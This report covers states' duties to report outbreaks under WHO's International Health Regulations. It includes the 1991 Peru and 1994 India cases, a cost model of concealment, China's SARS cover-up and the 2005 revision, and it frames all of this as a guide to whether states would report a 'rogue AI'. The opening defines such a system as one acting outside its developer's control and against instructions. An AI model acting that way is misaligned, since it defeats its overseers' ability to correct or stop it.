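# Outbreak reporting duties and state concealment under the International Health Regulations, and what they imply for reporting a rogue AI

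## Why would a state hide an outbreak?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, has binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders. These rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), apply to 197 states, including Russia and the United States. Their core duty, according to KJZZ's *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?*, is that a state must send WHO an official report, called a notification, within 24 hours of detecting a serious event. WHO cannot force a state to send one, and states have often kept quiet about outbreaks they knew of.

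Governments now face the related question of whether to promise to warn one another when an AI system goes rogue, meaning that it acts outside its developer's control and against its instructions, in a way that people cannot readily stop. Understanding why states have hidden outbreaks, and what has made them report, can help predict whether they would keep such a promise.

A state may fail to report an outbreak for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. It conceals an outbreak when it knowingly withholds or falsifies information about it. It misses an outbreak when its doctors and laboratories fail to detect the cases. It misreads an outbreak when it detects the cases but misinterprets them, for instance by mistaking a new disease for ordinary pneumonia, or ordinary pneumonia for plague.

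A 28-year-old technician at a Russian institute that studies plague died on 2 October 2026, and rumours of a laboratory leak followed. Russia did not notify WHO, which learned of the death from the media and asked for information on 3 October. Three days later Russian officials replied that the region had no plague, that the woman had been in hospital with severe pneumonia of unknown origin, and that about 200 of her contacts were in quarantine. Alexandra Phelan of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by KJZZ, considered the reply late and incomplete. An outsider cannot tell from these facts whether Russia hid a case of plague, misdiagnosed one, or had none to report.

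The causes call for different remedies, because better laboratories and more staff help a state that misses outbreaks but do much less for one that detects an outbreak and prefers not to report it.

### The duty from 1851 to 1969

The duty to report outbreaks grew out of the cholera epidemics that swept Europe from the 1830s on. Each country responded with its own quarantine rules, which delayed ships and cost merchants money. European states met in Paris in 1851, at the first International Sanitary Conference, to address both the disease and the quarantines. They adopted their first convention in 1892. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, describes two obligations that appeared in all the later agreements. Each state had to tell the others about outbreaks of certain diseases on its territory and keep its restrictions on trade and travel within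 what science and public health justified.

This amounted to a lopsided bargain. European and North American governments wanted protection from "Asiatic diseases", and the list of cholera, plague and yellow fever reflected that. The main convention covered no disease long common in Europe until 1926. The countries with the most to report were therefore seldom the ones that had designed the system.

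WHO took over this work after its founding in 1948. Its International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 replaced twelve older agreements with a single set of rules for six diseases, which bound every member state that did not reject them. In 1969 WHO renamed them the International Health Regulations, which by then covered only cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever.

The 1969 text of the Regulations survives as a schedule to the 1974 Act that made them law in South Africa. A national health administration had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of the first case of a listed disease. A "reasonably certain clinical diagnosis" was enough to require notification, with laboratory confirmation to follow. The administration had no duty to report a disease that was not on the list, however deadly it was.

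WHO relied mostly on what governments chose to send. It passed their notifications on to other health administrations and could share further surveillance data "when appropriate". But the chapter on notification did not require a government to answer when WHO heard of an outbreak from another source, and WHO could investigate on the spot only with the government's consent. In 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, WHO's member states removed it from the list, leaving the three diseases that delegates had discussed in 1851.

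States routinely broke both obligations, according to Fidler, and WHO officials were complaining about it by the late 1960s. Each failure encouraged the other. Cash and Narasimhan report in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* that governments that kept quiet defended their silence by citing the losses earlier reports had caused other countries.

### What disclosure cost Peru and India

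Peru's 1991 cholera outbreak became the standard example of the trade bans an outbreak can bring. On 29 January the health ministry received reports of a rise in gastroenteritis in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. By 9 February, 1,859 people with a clinical diagnosis of cholera had needed hospital care and 66 had died. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned Peruvian perishable food, while Argentina banned Peruvian fish and suspended an international football match. Within two weeks of the outbreak's start, the European Community was boycotting all Peruvian fish, and it later banned all Peruvian imports.

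Cash and Narasimhan put Peru's trade losses for 1991 at more than $770 million and cite an estimate of $150 million for lost tourism. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, put the combined loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million. The totals differ but are of the same order of magnitude, and Malani and Laxminarayan add that the loss far exceeded the epidemic's cost to Peru in health and productivity. The medical case for the bans was weak. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that April that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by imported food.

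Peru would probably have avoided only part of that loss by staying silent, and only for a while. Cholera soon appeared in Ecuador, Colombia and Chile, and an epidemic on that scale is hard to hide.

India lost more from a much smaller outbreak in 1994. On 20 September, a hospital in Surat, Gujarat, admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two of them died within a day. Their sputum contained rod-shaped bacteria resembling those that cause plague. Officials declared an outbreak at once instead of waiting about a week for laboratory confirmation, and India notified WHO, much as the 1969 rule on clinical diagnosis required.

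As many as 500,000 people fled Surat and its surroundings, and television carried the pictures abroad. Countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights. Bangladesh halted goods and people at its border crossings. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. WHO had not asked for any restrictions. At least 2.2 million tourists stayed away, and most estimates of the total loss exceed $2 billion.

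India had overestimated its outbreak. Doctors used a loose case definition, and the official count reached 876 cases and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no cases in the major cities, and a later Indian report concluded that none of the cases met WHO's bacteriological standard. Peru and Viet Nam had more confirmed plague cases in 1993 and 1994 but faced no restrictions. The penalty on India came from the fear the news caused and had little to do with the risk. Cash and Narasimhan expected other governments to learn from this and report less. They did not test that prediction, but it is plausible.

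Rules on what governments may restrict can prevent only some of these losses. Importers cancelled orders for Indian goods before their own governments had announced any policy. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* makes the general point that reporting states lose money through the choices of travellers and private firms as well as through official measures. The damage can also reach places with no cases. A World Travel and Tourism Council report described a steep fall in tourism throughout Africa after the Ebola epidemic of the mid-2010s.

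### Prestige, blame and war

Protecting trade is the best-documented motive for hiding an outbreak, because trade losses appear in statistics. An outbreak also embarrasses the people in charge, and the junior official who reports it may fear being blamed for it.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks, and interviews with 16 of them. Twenty-four of the 56 rated fear of punishment or blame as having a high impact on reporting. Twenty-three gave the same rating to fear of media exposure, 22 to pressure not to report, and 20 to fear of economic damage. One respondent wrote that disease-control staff tend to conceal outbreaks because they see an outbreak as reflecting their own mistake. Another wrote that heads of offices and politicians resist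 declaring an outbreak because it would affect their "credibility".

Staff shortages ranked above all of these, with 28. The respondents were volunteers reached through training programmes, and three-quarters worked in lower-middle-income countries, so the ranking is a rough guide at best. Most of the few respondents from high-income countries thought economic fears had no effect.

States at war may also hide an outbreak for military reasons. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, censors in the countries fighting the First World War suppressed or played down news of the disease, because the enemy could have learned from it how many soldiers were unfit and because it would have hurt morale at home. Spain was neutral, and its newspapers wrote freely about the epidemic, including the illness of King Alfonso XIII. The disease became known as the Spanish flu as a result, although there is no good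 evidence that it began in Spain. Promises of aid or fair treatment in trade would have done little to change the censors' decisions, because they were protecting the war effort.

### The choice as an inequality

A simple calculation brings these motives together. Suppose that a government knows of an outbreak and must either report it or hide it. Five quantities matter:

- L is the trade and travel loss that follows disclosure.
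- A is the aid that a report brings.
- p is the chance that others find out about an outbreak that the state has hidden.
- S is the extra penalty for having hidden it, such as lost trust or harsher restrictions.
- G is the expected harm to the state itself if secrecy lets the outbreak grow worse.

A state that reports loses L and gains A, so its net cost is L − A. A state that hides bears G in any case. With probability p it also bears L + S, because discovery brings the trade loss after all and the penalty on top. The expected cost of hiding is therefore p(L + S) + G. Reporting is the cheaper course when L − A is less than that sum, which rearranges to:

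(1 − p)L < A + pS + G

The left side is the loss that the state can expect to avoid by silence. The right side is everything that silence costs it. Solving for p gives the chance of discovery above which reporting pays:

p > (L − A − G) / (L + S)

With invented figures of L = 1,000, A = 50, S = 100 and G = 100, and an even chance of discovery, a government loses 650 on average by hiding the outbreak and 950 by reporting it. A government that cares only about its own losses would therefore hide it. Reporting leads to the smaller loss only if the chance of discovery, p, exceeds 850/1,100, or about 77%. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time by 250.

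| Change (all figures invented) | L | A | S | G | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 77% |
| More aid | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | 100 | 63% |
| Smaller trade loss | 750 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 71% |

Aid lowers the threshold most because every state that reports receives it. The penalty lowers it less because it falls only on a state that hides an outbreak and is found out. A general cut in trade losses lowers it least because it also helps states that are found out. If trading partners limited the cut to states that had reported promptly, the same 250 would have the same effect as aid and lower the threshold to 55%.

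If nobody outside could ever find out, p is zero, and a state reports only if aid and the harm at home together exceed the whole trade loss. G counts only harm to the state itself, so the calculation leaves out deaths abroad, which is the basic reason for having an international duty to report.

### A fuller model

Economists have studied the same choice as a game. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model a government that holds private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. In their 2007 working paper, a country first decides how much to spend on surveillance. If it then detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report it. After a report, WHO chooses how much medical help to give, and the country's trading partners choose their sanctions.

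In the basic version, the country reports if its losses from sanctions are no greater than the value of the help. That value is how much the help lowers the probability of a full epidemic, multiplied by the deaths an epidemic would cause at home, so aid and domestic harm (A and G in the inequality) form a single term. The basic version omits p because a country that stays silent is never sanctioned.

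In Malani and Laxminarayan's working paper, WHO cannot credibly threaten to withhold aid from a country with a reported outbreak, because it wants to contain the disease whatever happened before. Trading partners consider only their own losses from reduced trade, so they restrict it more than a planner who counted both sides' losses would. A country that stands to lose by reporting an outbreak also gains little from looking for one, so it will spend less on surveillance. This makes the distinction between concealing an outbreak and missing one less clear, because a government can deliberately avoid finding out. Subsidizing surveillance does not solve the problem, because the government still decides whether to report what it finds.

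The 2011 paper has three main findings, and two of them run against intuition.

Some sanctions encourage reporting. If trading partners already restrict trade with a country because they suspect an undetected outbreak, that country has less to lose by reporting one. In the invented figures above, if partners already withhold 200 worth of trade on suspicion, the threshold for reporting falls from 77% to about 72%.

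Better detection technology may fail to increase reporting because it makes silence more attractive. A more reliable test makes a positive report more convincing, so the sanctions that follow are heavier. It also makes a country that reports nothing look safer, so suspicion harms it less.

Third, Malani and Laxminarayan regard informal surveillance, such as news reports and rumours, as an important way to make outbreaks public that is less likely to discourage governments from disclosing them. They were more cautious in the 2007 version, where they said that making rumours more specific, so that fewer are false alarms, might reduce both surveillance and reporting.

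### A test on meningitis reports

Governments do not publish their values for L and p, but in one case outside events changed the incentives to report at known dates. After an outbreak at the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine that many could not afford. Countries that sent pilgrims then had less incentive to report outbreaks, because they had reason to fear that a report would single out their citizens. In 1996 the incentive to report grew when an international group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases showed that an outbreak had crossed a set threshold.

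Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tracked which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases to WHO each year. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting each year, compared with the earlier trend. Once access to vaccine depended on reporting, the trend reversed, and about 6% more countries reported each year. Neither change applied to measles, and measles reporting showed no comparable shifts.

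The evidence on aid is the stronger of the two. When Laxminarayan and colleagues compared meningitis with measles, the rise after 1996 remained, while the fall after 1988 shrank to 3.4% a year and became only weakly significant. WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis along with the vaccine scheme, which could account for part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that a better method should have helped most in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, but the rise was larger outside it. They concede that their observational data cannot prove causation.

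In the earlier fall, reporting dropped sharply outside the belt and much less inside it, which fits the role of p. A country with regular epidemics could not credibly claim to have none, so it had little to gain from silence.

### More than one decision-maker

The inequality treats a state as a single actor with one set of incentives. But news of an outbreak passes from a clinic to a district office, a province and a ministry before it reaches WHO, and each office has its own reasons to report or withhold it. A provincial health chief may lose his job over an outbreak, while the aid goes to the ministry and much of the harm from a wider epidemic falls on other provinces. He can therefore be better off staying silent even when the country as a whole would gain from reporting.

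Talwar and colleagues' interviews include several such cases. One epidemiologist had investigated cholera in a municipality whose authorities did not want to declare an outbreak because the municipality depended on tourism. Another described a province that would not report chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to the central level, because a disease that "should not happen" there would mean trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. In a case like that, the province conceals the outbreak without the ministry knowing. WHO deals with the state as a whole, so it sees only that no notification has come.

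Treating reporting as a single yes-or-no choice also leaves out timing. A government can stay silent today and report next week, when the chance of discovery has grown. Short delays are therefore tempting even where permanent secrecy would be foolish, and they need not involve any wish to deceive. One interviewee described a routine of confirming and responding to an outbreak first and writing to WHO a week or two later, which is a long time for a fast-moving disease.

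Penalties may also affect a frightened official differently than a government. Only 11 of the 56 respondents thought that punishing people who fail to report would do much to improve reporting, compared with 25 for rewards and 40 for training in what to report and how. The epidemiologist who described the chikungunya case also explained how some news gets past a reluctant province. A doctor who knew someone at the health ministry told the ministry directly, and national officials began to investigate.

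## What did China conceal about SARS in 2003, and how did it come out?

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an often fatal pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It became the best-known case of a state hiding an outbreak, and it pushed WHO's member states to finish rewriting the International Health Regulations. Chinese officials lied about SARS, but for much of the first three months they also failed to understand it.

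### The first three months

The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, Guangdong province. More cases appeared in other Guangdong cities in December. Health experts who went to one of these cities, Heyuan, on 2 January concluded that a virus was responsible. The health ministry in Beijing knew of the disease by 20 January, when its experts reached Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, reconstructs these events in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

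On 27 January experts from the ministry and the province sent the provincial health bureau a report on the disease. It was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most health workers had already left for the Lunar New Year holiday, and the public heard nothing.

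On 8 February, people in Guangzhou began passing around a text message about a "fatal flu" in the city. They forwarded it more than 125 million times in three days, according to *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008), a chronology that draws on a US government audit. Shoppers emptied pharmacies of antibiotics. On 11 February, Guangdong officials announced 305 cases and 5 deaths at press conferences. WHO received its first official report of the outbreak, with the same figures, that day, 87 days after the first patient fell ill.

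Peterson's chronology has WHO's Beijing office asking the ministry on 10 February about an email that alleged more than 100 deaths, and WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the ministry's first contact with WHO to 11 February. On those dates, China was answering a question about an outbreak that many people in Guangdong were already discussing. Huang dates the first contact to about 7 February, which would suggest that China volunteered the news.

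### What the monitoring networks picked up

WHO had also been hearing about Guangdong from unofficial sources (news, doctors' posts, laboratories and monitoring networks), which report outbreaks without the government's approval. Two of the networks were important in 2003.

Health Canada, the Canadian health department, developed the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a search system that WHO had used since 1997. In 2003 it searched more than 950 news feeds and online discussion groups for key words. It collected over 18,000 items a day, and software and human analysts picked out about 200 that deserved a closer look from WHO. WHO said GPHIN gave it the first hint of about 40% of the outbreaks it investigated and verified each year.

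ProMED-mail is an email list on infectious diseases. It had 40,000 subscribers in 165 countries at the time, most of them doctors, scientists and public health staff. A post by one subscriber reaches all the others directly, so ProMED can carry news that no newspaper has printed, whereas GPHIN depends on what is already online.

GPHIN relayed Chinese media reports of unusual infections in Guangdong to WHO on 27 November, eleven days after the first patient fell ill. But the system could present information only in English and French. Its analysts translated the titles of some Chinese articles and emailed the originals by hand. GPHIN issued its first English report on the "atypical pneumonia" on 21 January, almost two months later. ProMED published a post titled "Pneumonia - China (Guangdong)" on 10 February, the day before China's announcement.

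WHO followed up the early signal by asking China twice, on 5 and 11 December, about the outbreaks. On 12 December the ministry described 23 cases of influenza in a pattern normal for the season. That answer may have been honest, because ordinary influenza was also circulating in Guangdong. An early rumour of a new pneumonia looks much like a rumour of flu, and WHO had no power to check for itself. The networks therefore raised the chance of discovery (p in the earlier inequality) less than their speed would suggest. They detected the outbreak in November, but it became hard to deny only in February, after text messages, an email and a ProMED post.

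### The hotel in Hong Kong

On 21 February Liu Jianlun, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong, was already ill when he checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 12 other guests and visitors on the ninth floor. Some of them started outbreaks in Hong Kong's hospitals, and others carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. By the end of the epidemic, Hong Kong, Viet Nam, Singapore and Canada had 2,307 of the 2,769 cases outside mainland China.

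WHO concluded that the failure to report early cases openly had made further international spread "almost inevitable", which is probably too strong. Secrecy did stop the January report from reaching Hong Kong's health authorities. But Guangdong announced the outbreak on 11 February, ten days before Liu travelled, and Hong Kong set up special surveillance for severe pneumonia on 14 February. Liu also knew the disease at first hand. Openness in January might have prepared more hospitals, but it is much less certain that a fuller announcement from Guangdong in February would have kept Liu at home.

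After announcing the outbreak, officials played down the danger. Guangzhou's government claimed the illness was "comprehensively" under control, and on 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting on it.

### Travel advice without clear authority

Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, raised the alarm on 28 February about pneumonia cases in a hospital there. He died of SARS a month later. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. On 15 March, with reports of more than 150 cases, it named the disease and issued an emergency advisory to travellers, airlines and health workers. On 2 April it recommended that people postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. It extended this advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto on 23 April.

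WHO used information from its own teams and from unofficial sources instead of relaying what governments reported, and it published advice that the affected governments disputed. The 1969 Regulations gave it no clear legal authority to do this.

WHO concluded that its March advisory had worked, because every place that later imported cases, except provinces within China, either prevented further transmission or kept it very low. WHO was judging its own measure, but hospital staff in several countries also cited the advisory as a reason they recognised their first cases.

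The advice applied to open governments as well as secretive ones. Canada had reported its cases, yet WHO listed Toronto on the same day as Beijing. Health Canada formally protested that WHO had used outdated information, and WHO withdrew the advice a week later. The Canadian Tourism Commission estimated that the outbreak had cost the industry close to $519 million. WHO had added to that loss, which it had not done in Peru or India. Guénaël Rodier, who directed WHO's disease surveillance work, warned in a personal article that the Toronto advice could make less open countries afraid to report.

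### Beijing's missing cases

The Chinese government's plainest falsehoods were about Beijing. No. 301 Military Hospital admitted the city's first known SARS patient at the start of March. Philip Cunningham recounts in Nieman Reports that on 25 March the health ministry announced it had found no recent cases in Beijing or anywhere else in China. A day later China raised the count for Guangdong from 305 cases to 792. On 3 April, the day after WHO's travel advice, Health Minister Zhang Wenkang told reporters that Beijing had seen 12 cases and 3 deaths and that the disease was under control.

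Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired 71-year-old surgeon at the No. 301 hospital, heard this and did not believe it. He asked colleagues at other military hospitals what they were seeing, and on 4 April he faxed a statement to China's state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station. Neither answered. Susan Jakes, then a correspondent for TIME, recalls in *My Meeting With Jiang Yanyong* that she got a copy through a friend on 8 April. The statement gave his name and two home telephone numbers.

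TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) made Jiang's account public. He said that one military hospital, No. 309, had admitted 60 SARS patients, 7 of whom had died. He also said that at a meeting around the time of the legislature's March session, health ministry officials had told hospital leaders that SARS was in Beijing and had forbidden them to publicise it. Another Beijing doctor confirmed to TIME that medical staff had received such an order.

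WHO's inspectors got into the military hospitals on 15 April. *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (TIME, 2003) reports doctors' accounts of how hospitals hid SARS patients from them. Staff at No. 309 moved 46 patients to a hotel on the hospital grounds. The civilian China-Japan Friendship Hospital put 31 infected doctors, nurses and other workers into ambulances, which drove around the city until the inspectors had gone. The witnesses were anonymous and the hospitals refused to comment, but at each hospital a doctor confirmed what an earlier source had told TIME.

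That account suggests how the city's total stayed so low. The doctor at the Friendship Hospital said that it had 56 confirmed patients and had reported 41 to the authorities, at a time when the official total for all of Beijing was 37. If he was right, the hospital left out some cases and the authorities left out others.

WHO's team called Jiang's allegations "very credible" on 16 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS*. The Communist Party's top leaders met the next day and warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count ninefold, and the Party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their posts. The table compares the official counts with outside estimates, including Jiang's citywide figure, reported in PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003).

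| Date in 2003 | Official count for Beijing | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases, 3 deaths | – |
| 8–9 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | Jiang: 106 cases, at least 7 deaths |
| 16 April | 37 cases, 4 deaths | Alan Schnur of WHO: 100 to 200 cases |
| 20 April | 339 cases, 18 deaths | – |
| 21 April | 448 cases | – |

The government was already under pressure before Jiang came forward. Western newspapers had been reporting a cover-up since February, and WHO's travel advice was hurting business. Jiang gave WHO a named witness and specific hospitals to ask about. He was provoked by the minister's false statement, which the minister had made in response to the travel advice. The government published a more accurate account only after Jiang, who worked inside the system, had exposed the lie.

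### Who kept what from whom

Information about SARS got stuck between the provinces and the central government, between the army and the health ministry, and between the ministry and WHO.

Guangdong told the ministry about the disease in January, but the "top secret" mark barred its health officials from discussing it with other provinces. Doctors in Beijing therefore knew little about SARS when their first patient arrived. In Inner Mongolia, a patient who sought treatment around 20 March did not get the right diagnosis until early April. The ministry could not make up for this because provincial governments controlled their own health bureaus' staff and budgets, so the ministry's instructions to them were closer to advice than orders. Beijing's city government, which ranks with the provinces, refused the ministry's help and, by Huang's account, hid the real situation from the Party leadership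 until April.

The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals under its own health system, and these hospitals withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. Meanwhile, the ministry insisted that its totals included the military hospitals' cases. Guangdong counted cases from its military hospitals, so the gap in Beijing was avoidable.

The divide also affected the science. On 18 February a leading government virologist blamed the outbreak on chlamydia, a type of bacterium, and the government adopted his view. Army researchers suspected a coronavirus two days later but thought their evidence too weak to contradict him. They confirmed their finding on 21 March and the army passed it to the ministry, which did not publish it. Three laboratories in WHO's network found the virus independently within days.

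The ministry invited WHO's experts to China and then kept them away from the outbreak. A team that came in late February could not investigate. Another team arrived in late March and waited until 2 April for permission to visit Guangdong. The inspectors who finally entered Beijing's military hospitals could not release details of what they saw without the defence ministry's consent.

Gao Qiang, the vice-minister who took over from Zhang, denied a cover-up. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* reports that he attributed the sudden increase to hospitals under different authorities not sharing their statistics, and to suspected cases that doctors had only recently confirmed. WHO's team had found such a reporting gap, so his explanation probably accounts for part of the increase, but it cannot explain the order to keep quiet or the patients in the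 ambulances. A retired doctor also told TIME that she had seen an internal ministry report of 200 to 300 confirmed cases in Beijing when the public figure was 37.

### Secrecy, the calendar and ignorance

Chinese law made it safer for local officials to say nothing about an outbreak. Under the rules implementing the State Secrets Law, any outbreak of an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed one earlier risked punishment. A 1989 law on infectious diseases required provincial governments to publicise epidemics, but only once the ministry had authorised them to. Atypical pneumonia was not on that law's list of diseases, so local officials had no legal duty to report it.

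Officials also had political reasons to wait. The Party had chosen new leaders in November 2002, just as the outbreak began. Guangdong's new provincial government took office on 20 January. In March the National People's Congress, China's legislature, met to install a new national government, and city officials in Beijing kept the epidemic quiet for fear of disturbing it. Huang thinks the top leaders were so busy preparing for the Congress that they gave no explicit order on SARS until 2 April, though he concedes that nobody outside the leadership knows what happened within it.

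The timing of the Congress explains the silence of early March better than it explains the false figures of April, when the Congress was over. By then officials had earlier statements to defend and careers to protect, and China risked losing foreign visitors. On 6 April the new premier, Wen Jiabao, publicly welcomed foreigners to China for tourism and business.

Huang also offers a partial defence of the early delay. The secret January report contained no warning that the disease was highly contagious and no call for strict precautions. The scientists had misidentified the cause, and even Canada, which had far more warning, struggled to control its outbreak. The ministry also had some basis for claiming in mid-February that the outbreak was coming under control, since later data show that cases in Guangdong peaked in the first week of that month. WHO's experts judged in April that the province's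 health system had responded well.

Ignorance is therefore a reasonable explanation for much of what happened in December and January. It is a weaker explanation for February, because about a third of the 305 patients China reported on 11 February were health workers, which was strong evidence that the disease spread easily in hospitals. It does not explain what happened in Beijing in April, since officials could count the patients in their wards without understanding the virus.

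### Did China break the law?

China had no duty to notify WHO about SARS under the 1969 Regulations, though people often describe its silence as a breach of its international obligations. The Regulations required states to report only three diseases, and SARS was not one of them. The Chinese authorities considered pneumonic plague as a possible cause and ruled it out. A diagnosis of plague would have given them 24 hours to notify WHO, but they had no deadline for an unknown disease that was spreading among hospital staff.

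The Regulations also did not oblige China to answer WHO's questions in December or to admit its inspectors in March. The minister gave false figures in April, but this did not breach a reporting duty, because the Regulations did not require China to report SARS. Anyone who argues that states must warn their neighbours of any grave danger has to base that duty on another part of international law.

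SARS is good evidence of why officials hide an outbreak, but not of whether a legal duty to report would stop them, because China had no such duty at the time. WHO had begun revising the Regulations in 1996 to cover more diseases, but had not finished when SARS appeared.

### What the silence cost, and what China changed

WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that the chains of transmission had ended. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, including 5,327 cases and 349 deaths in mainland China. Press accounts that give more than 800 deaths reflect a provisional total from July 2003. Viet Nam, which reported its first cases promptly and asked for WHO's help, had 63 cases and was the first country to stop local transmission. It also had an easier task, since its outbreak began with one imported case in one hospital.

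Huang cites an estimate that SARS took 0.7 percentage points off China's economic output for 2003. Nobody can say how much of that loss came from the concealment rather than the disease. But outsiders stopped believing China's figures specifically because it had lied. In early June, when China reported only three new cases in a day, the WHO spokesman Ian Simpson told PBS NewsHour (2003) that the country "has a credibility problem". The decline in cases was real, and three weeks later WHO lifted its last travel advice, for Beijing.

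China changed its reporting rules during the epidemic. From mid-April, every province had to report each day's SARS cases by noon the next day. New regulations of 12 May required officials to report public health emergencies promptly and truthfully. The government also began to build an internet-based system that would let local hospitals report suspected SARS cases directly to the ministry and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Hospital reports would no longer have to pass through city and provincial officials, who could delay them or lower their case counts.

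The new system closed the gap between hospitals and the ministry, but the central government still decided whether to tell WHO or the public. The May regulations gave citizens no right to information about an outbreak. On the day they appeared, a Beijing newspaper reported that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years, and the police investigated 107 cases of SARS rumours sent by phone or internet.

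The government disciplined nearly 1,000 local officials by the end of May, and it made officials sign pledges that held them personally responsible for SARS cases in their areas. But Huang points out that such pledges give officials a new reason to lie when an outbreak comes. He found that reported case numbers tended to fall soon after senior leaders demanded fewer cases.

Jiang remained free in 2003, but in 2004 he wrote to the premier asking for an official reassessment of the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He later spent eight months under house arrest. When he died in March 2023, Hong Kong Free Press found no mention of his death in mainland media.

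## What must a state report under the 2005 Regulations?

The 2005 Regulations, which replaced the 1969 rules, require a state to notify WHO of any event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which WHO's Director-General can formally declare. The duty covers diseases not yet identified, as well as chemical and radiological events. China's health ministry knew of SARS by 20 January 2003. If the new duty had applied then, the ministry would probably have had to notify WHO by about 23 January, nearly three weeks earlier than it did.

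### How SARS sped up the revision

Member states asked for new Regulations in May 1995. By Fidler's account, the target date for finishing them then slipped four times, from 1998 to 2004. Part of the delay came from deciding what should replace the short list of diseases. A draft of January 1998 would have had states report syndromes, such as acute haemorrhagic fever or acute respiratory syndrome, without waiting for a diagnosis. In pilot studies, syndromes proved difficult to report in the field, and WHO could not attach fixed control measures to a syndrome as it could to cholera. By 2001 WHO had moved to a broader idea, under which states would report any public health risk of urgent international concern and use a "decision tree" to help them recognise one.

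WHO changed its practice without waiting for new law. It collected outbreak news from any source, and between January 1998 and March 2002 it identified and investigated 538 outbreaks of international concern in 132 countries. Under the old practice, it had only once published news of a listed disease that the affected government had not reported, in 1970, when Guinea kept quiet about cholera. The Director-General admitted that the Regulations did not support his decision. Governments accepted the wider use of unofficial sources fairly easily. According to Fidler, they wanted WHO to check internet rumours before the rumours disrupted trade.

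SARS made the revision urgent. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO member states vote, passed a resolution on 28 May 2003, during the epidemic. The resolution, published in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), cites SARS and "the inadequacy of the current Regulations". It set up a working group of governments to prepare a new version for 2005, urged each state to name officials whom WHO could reach at any time, and asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account.

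The Assembly was more cautious about inspections. WHO's secretariat had put forward a draft on 16 May, also titled *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), which referred to WHO teams conducting on-the-spot studies "after informing the government concerned". This could be read as requiring WHO only to give notice before sending a team. The version the Assembly adopted twelve days later has WHO collaborate with the national authorities in conducting such studies. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), a statement issued the same day, nonetheless described the resolution as confirming WHO's authority to investigate on the spot.

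Mary Whelan, an Irish diplomat, chaired the negotiations that followed. In *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008), she writes that governments agreed on the objective from the start but not on the means. They met in November 2004 and in February and May 2005, and finished at about five in the morning on 14 May. One delegation made clear that it did not join the consensus, but the Assembly adopted the Regulations unanimously on 23 May 2005. They entered into force in June 2007.

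The Regulations bind a WHO member state unless it objects in time, under two articles of WHO's constitution (American Society of International Law, ASIL Insights, 2024). States had 18 months to reject the 2005 text or enter a reservation. They have since amended parts of it, most recently in 2024.

### A cluster in a port city

Suppose that in 2015 a dock worker in a large port city falls ill with severe pneumonia. Eleven days later a hospital doctor notices that seven patients have the same illness. Two of them have died, two others are nurses, and tests for the usual causes have come back negative. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) would apply to this outbreak.

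The hospital must immediately report any illness or deaths above the level it would expect for that time and place. The city or provincial health office must confirm the report and, if the event is urgent, pass it to the national level. An event counts as urgent if its impact is serious, or if it is unusual and likely to spread. Each state had until mid-2012, five years after the Regulations took effect, to build the staff and laboratories for this, and could obtain extensions of up to four more years. Whelan writes that developing countries had hesitated to accept this duty because the text would not specify what financial help they would get.

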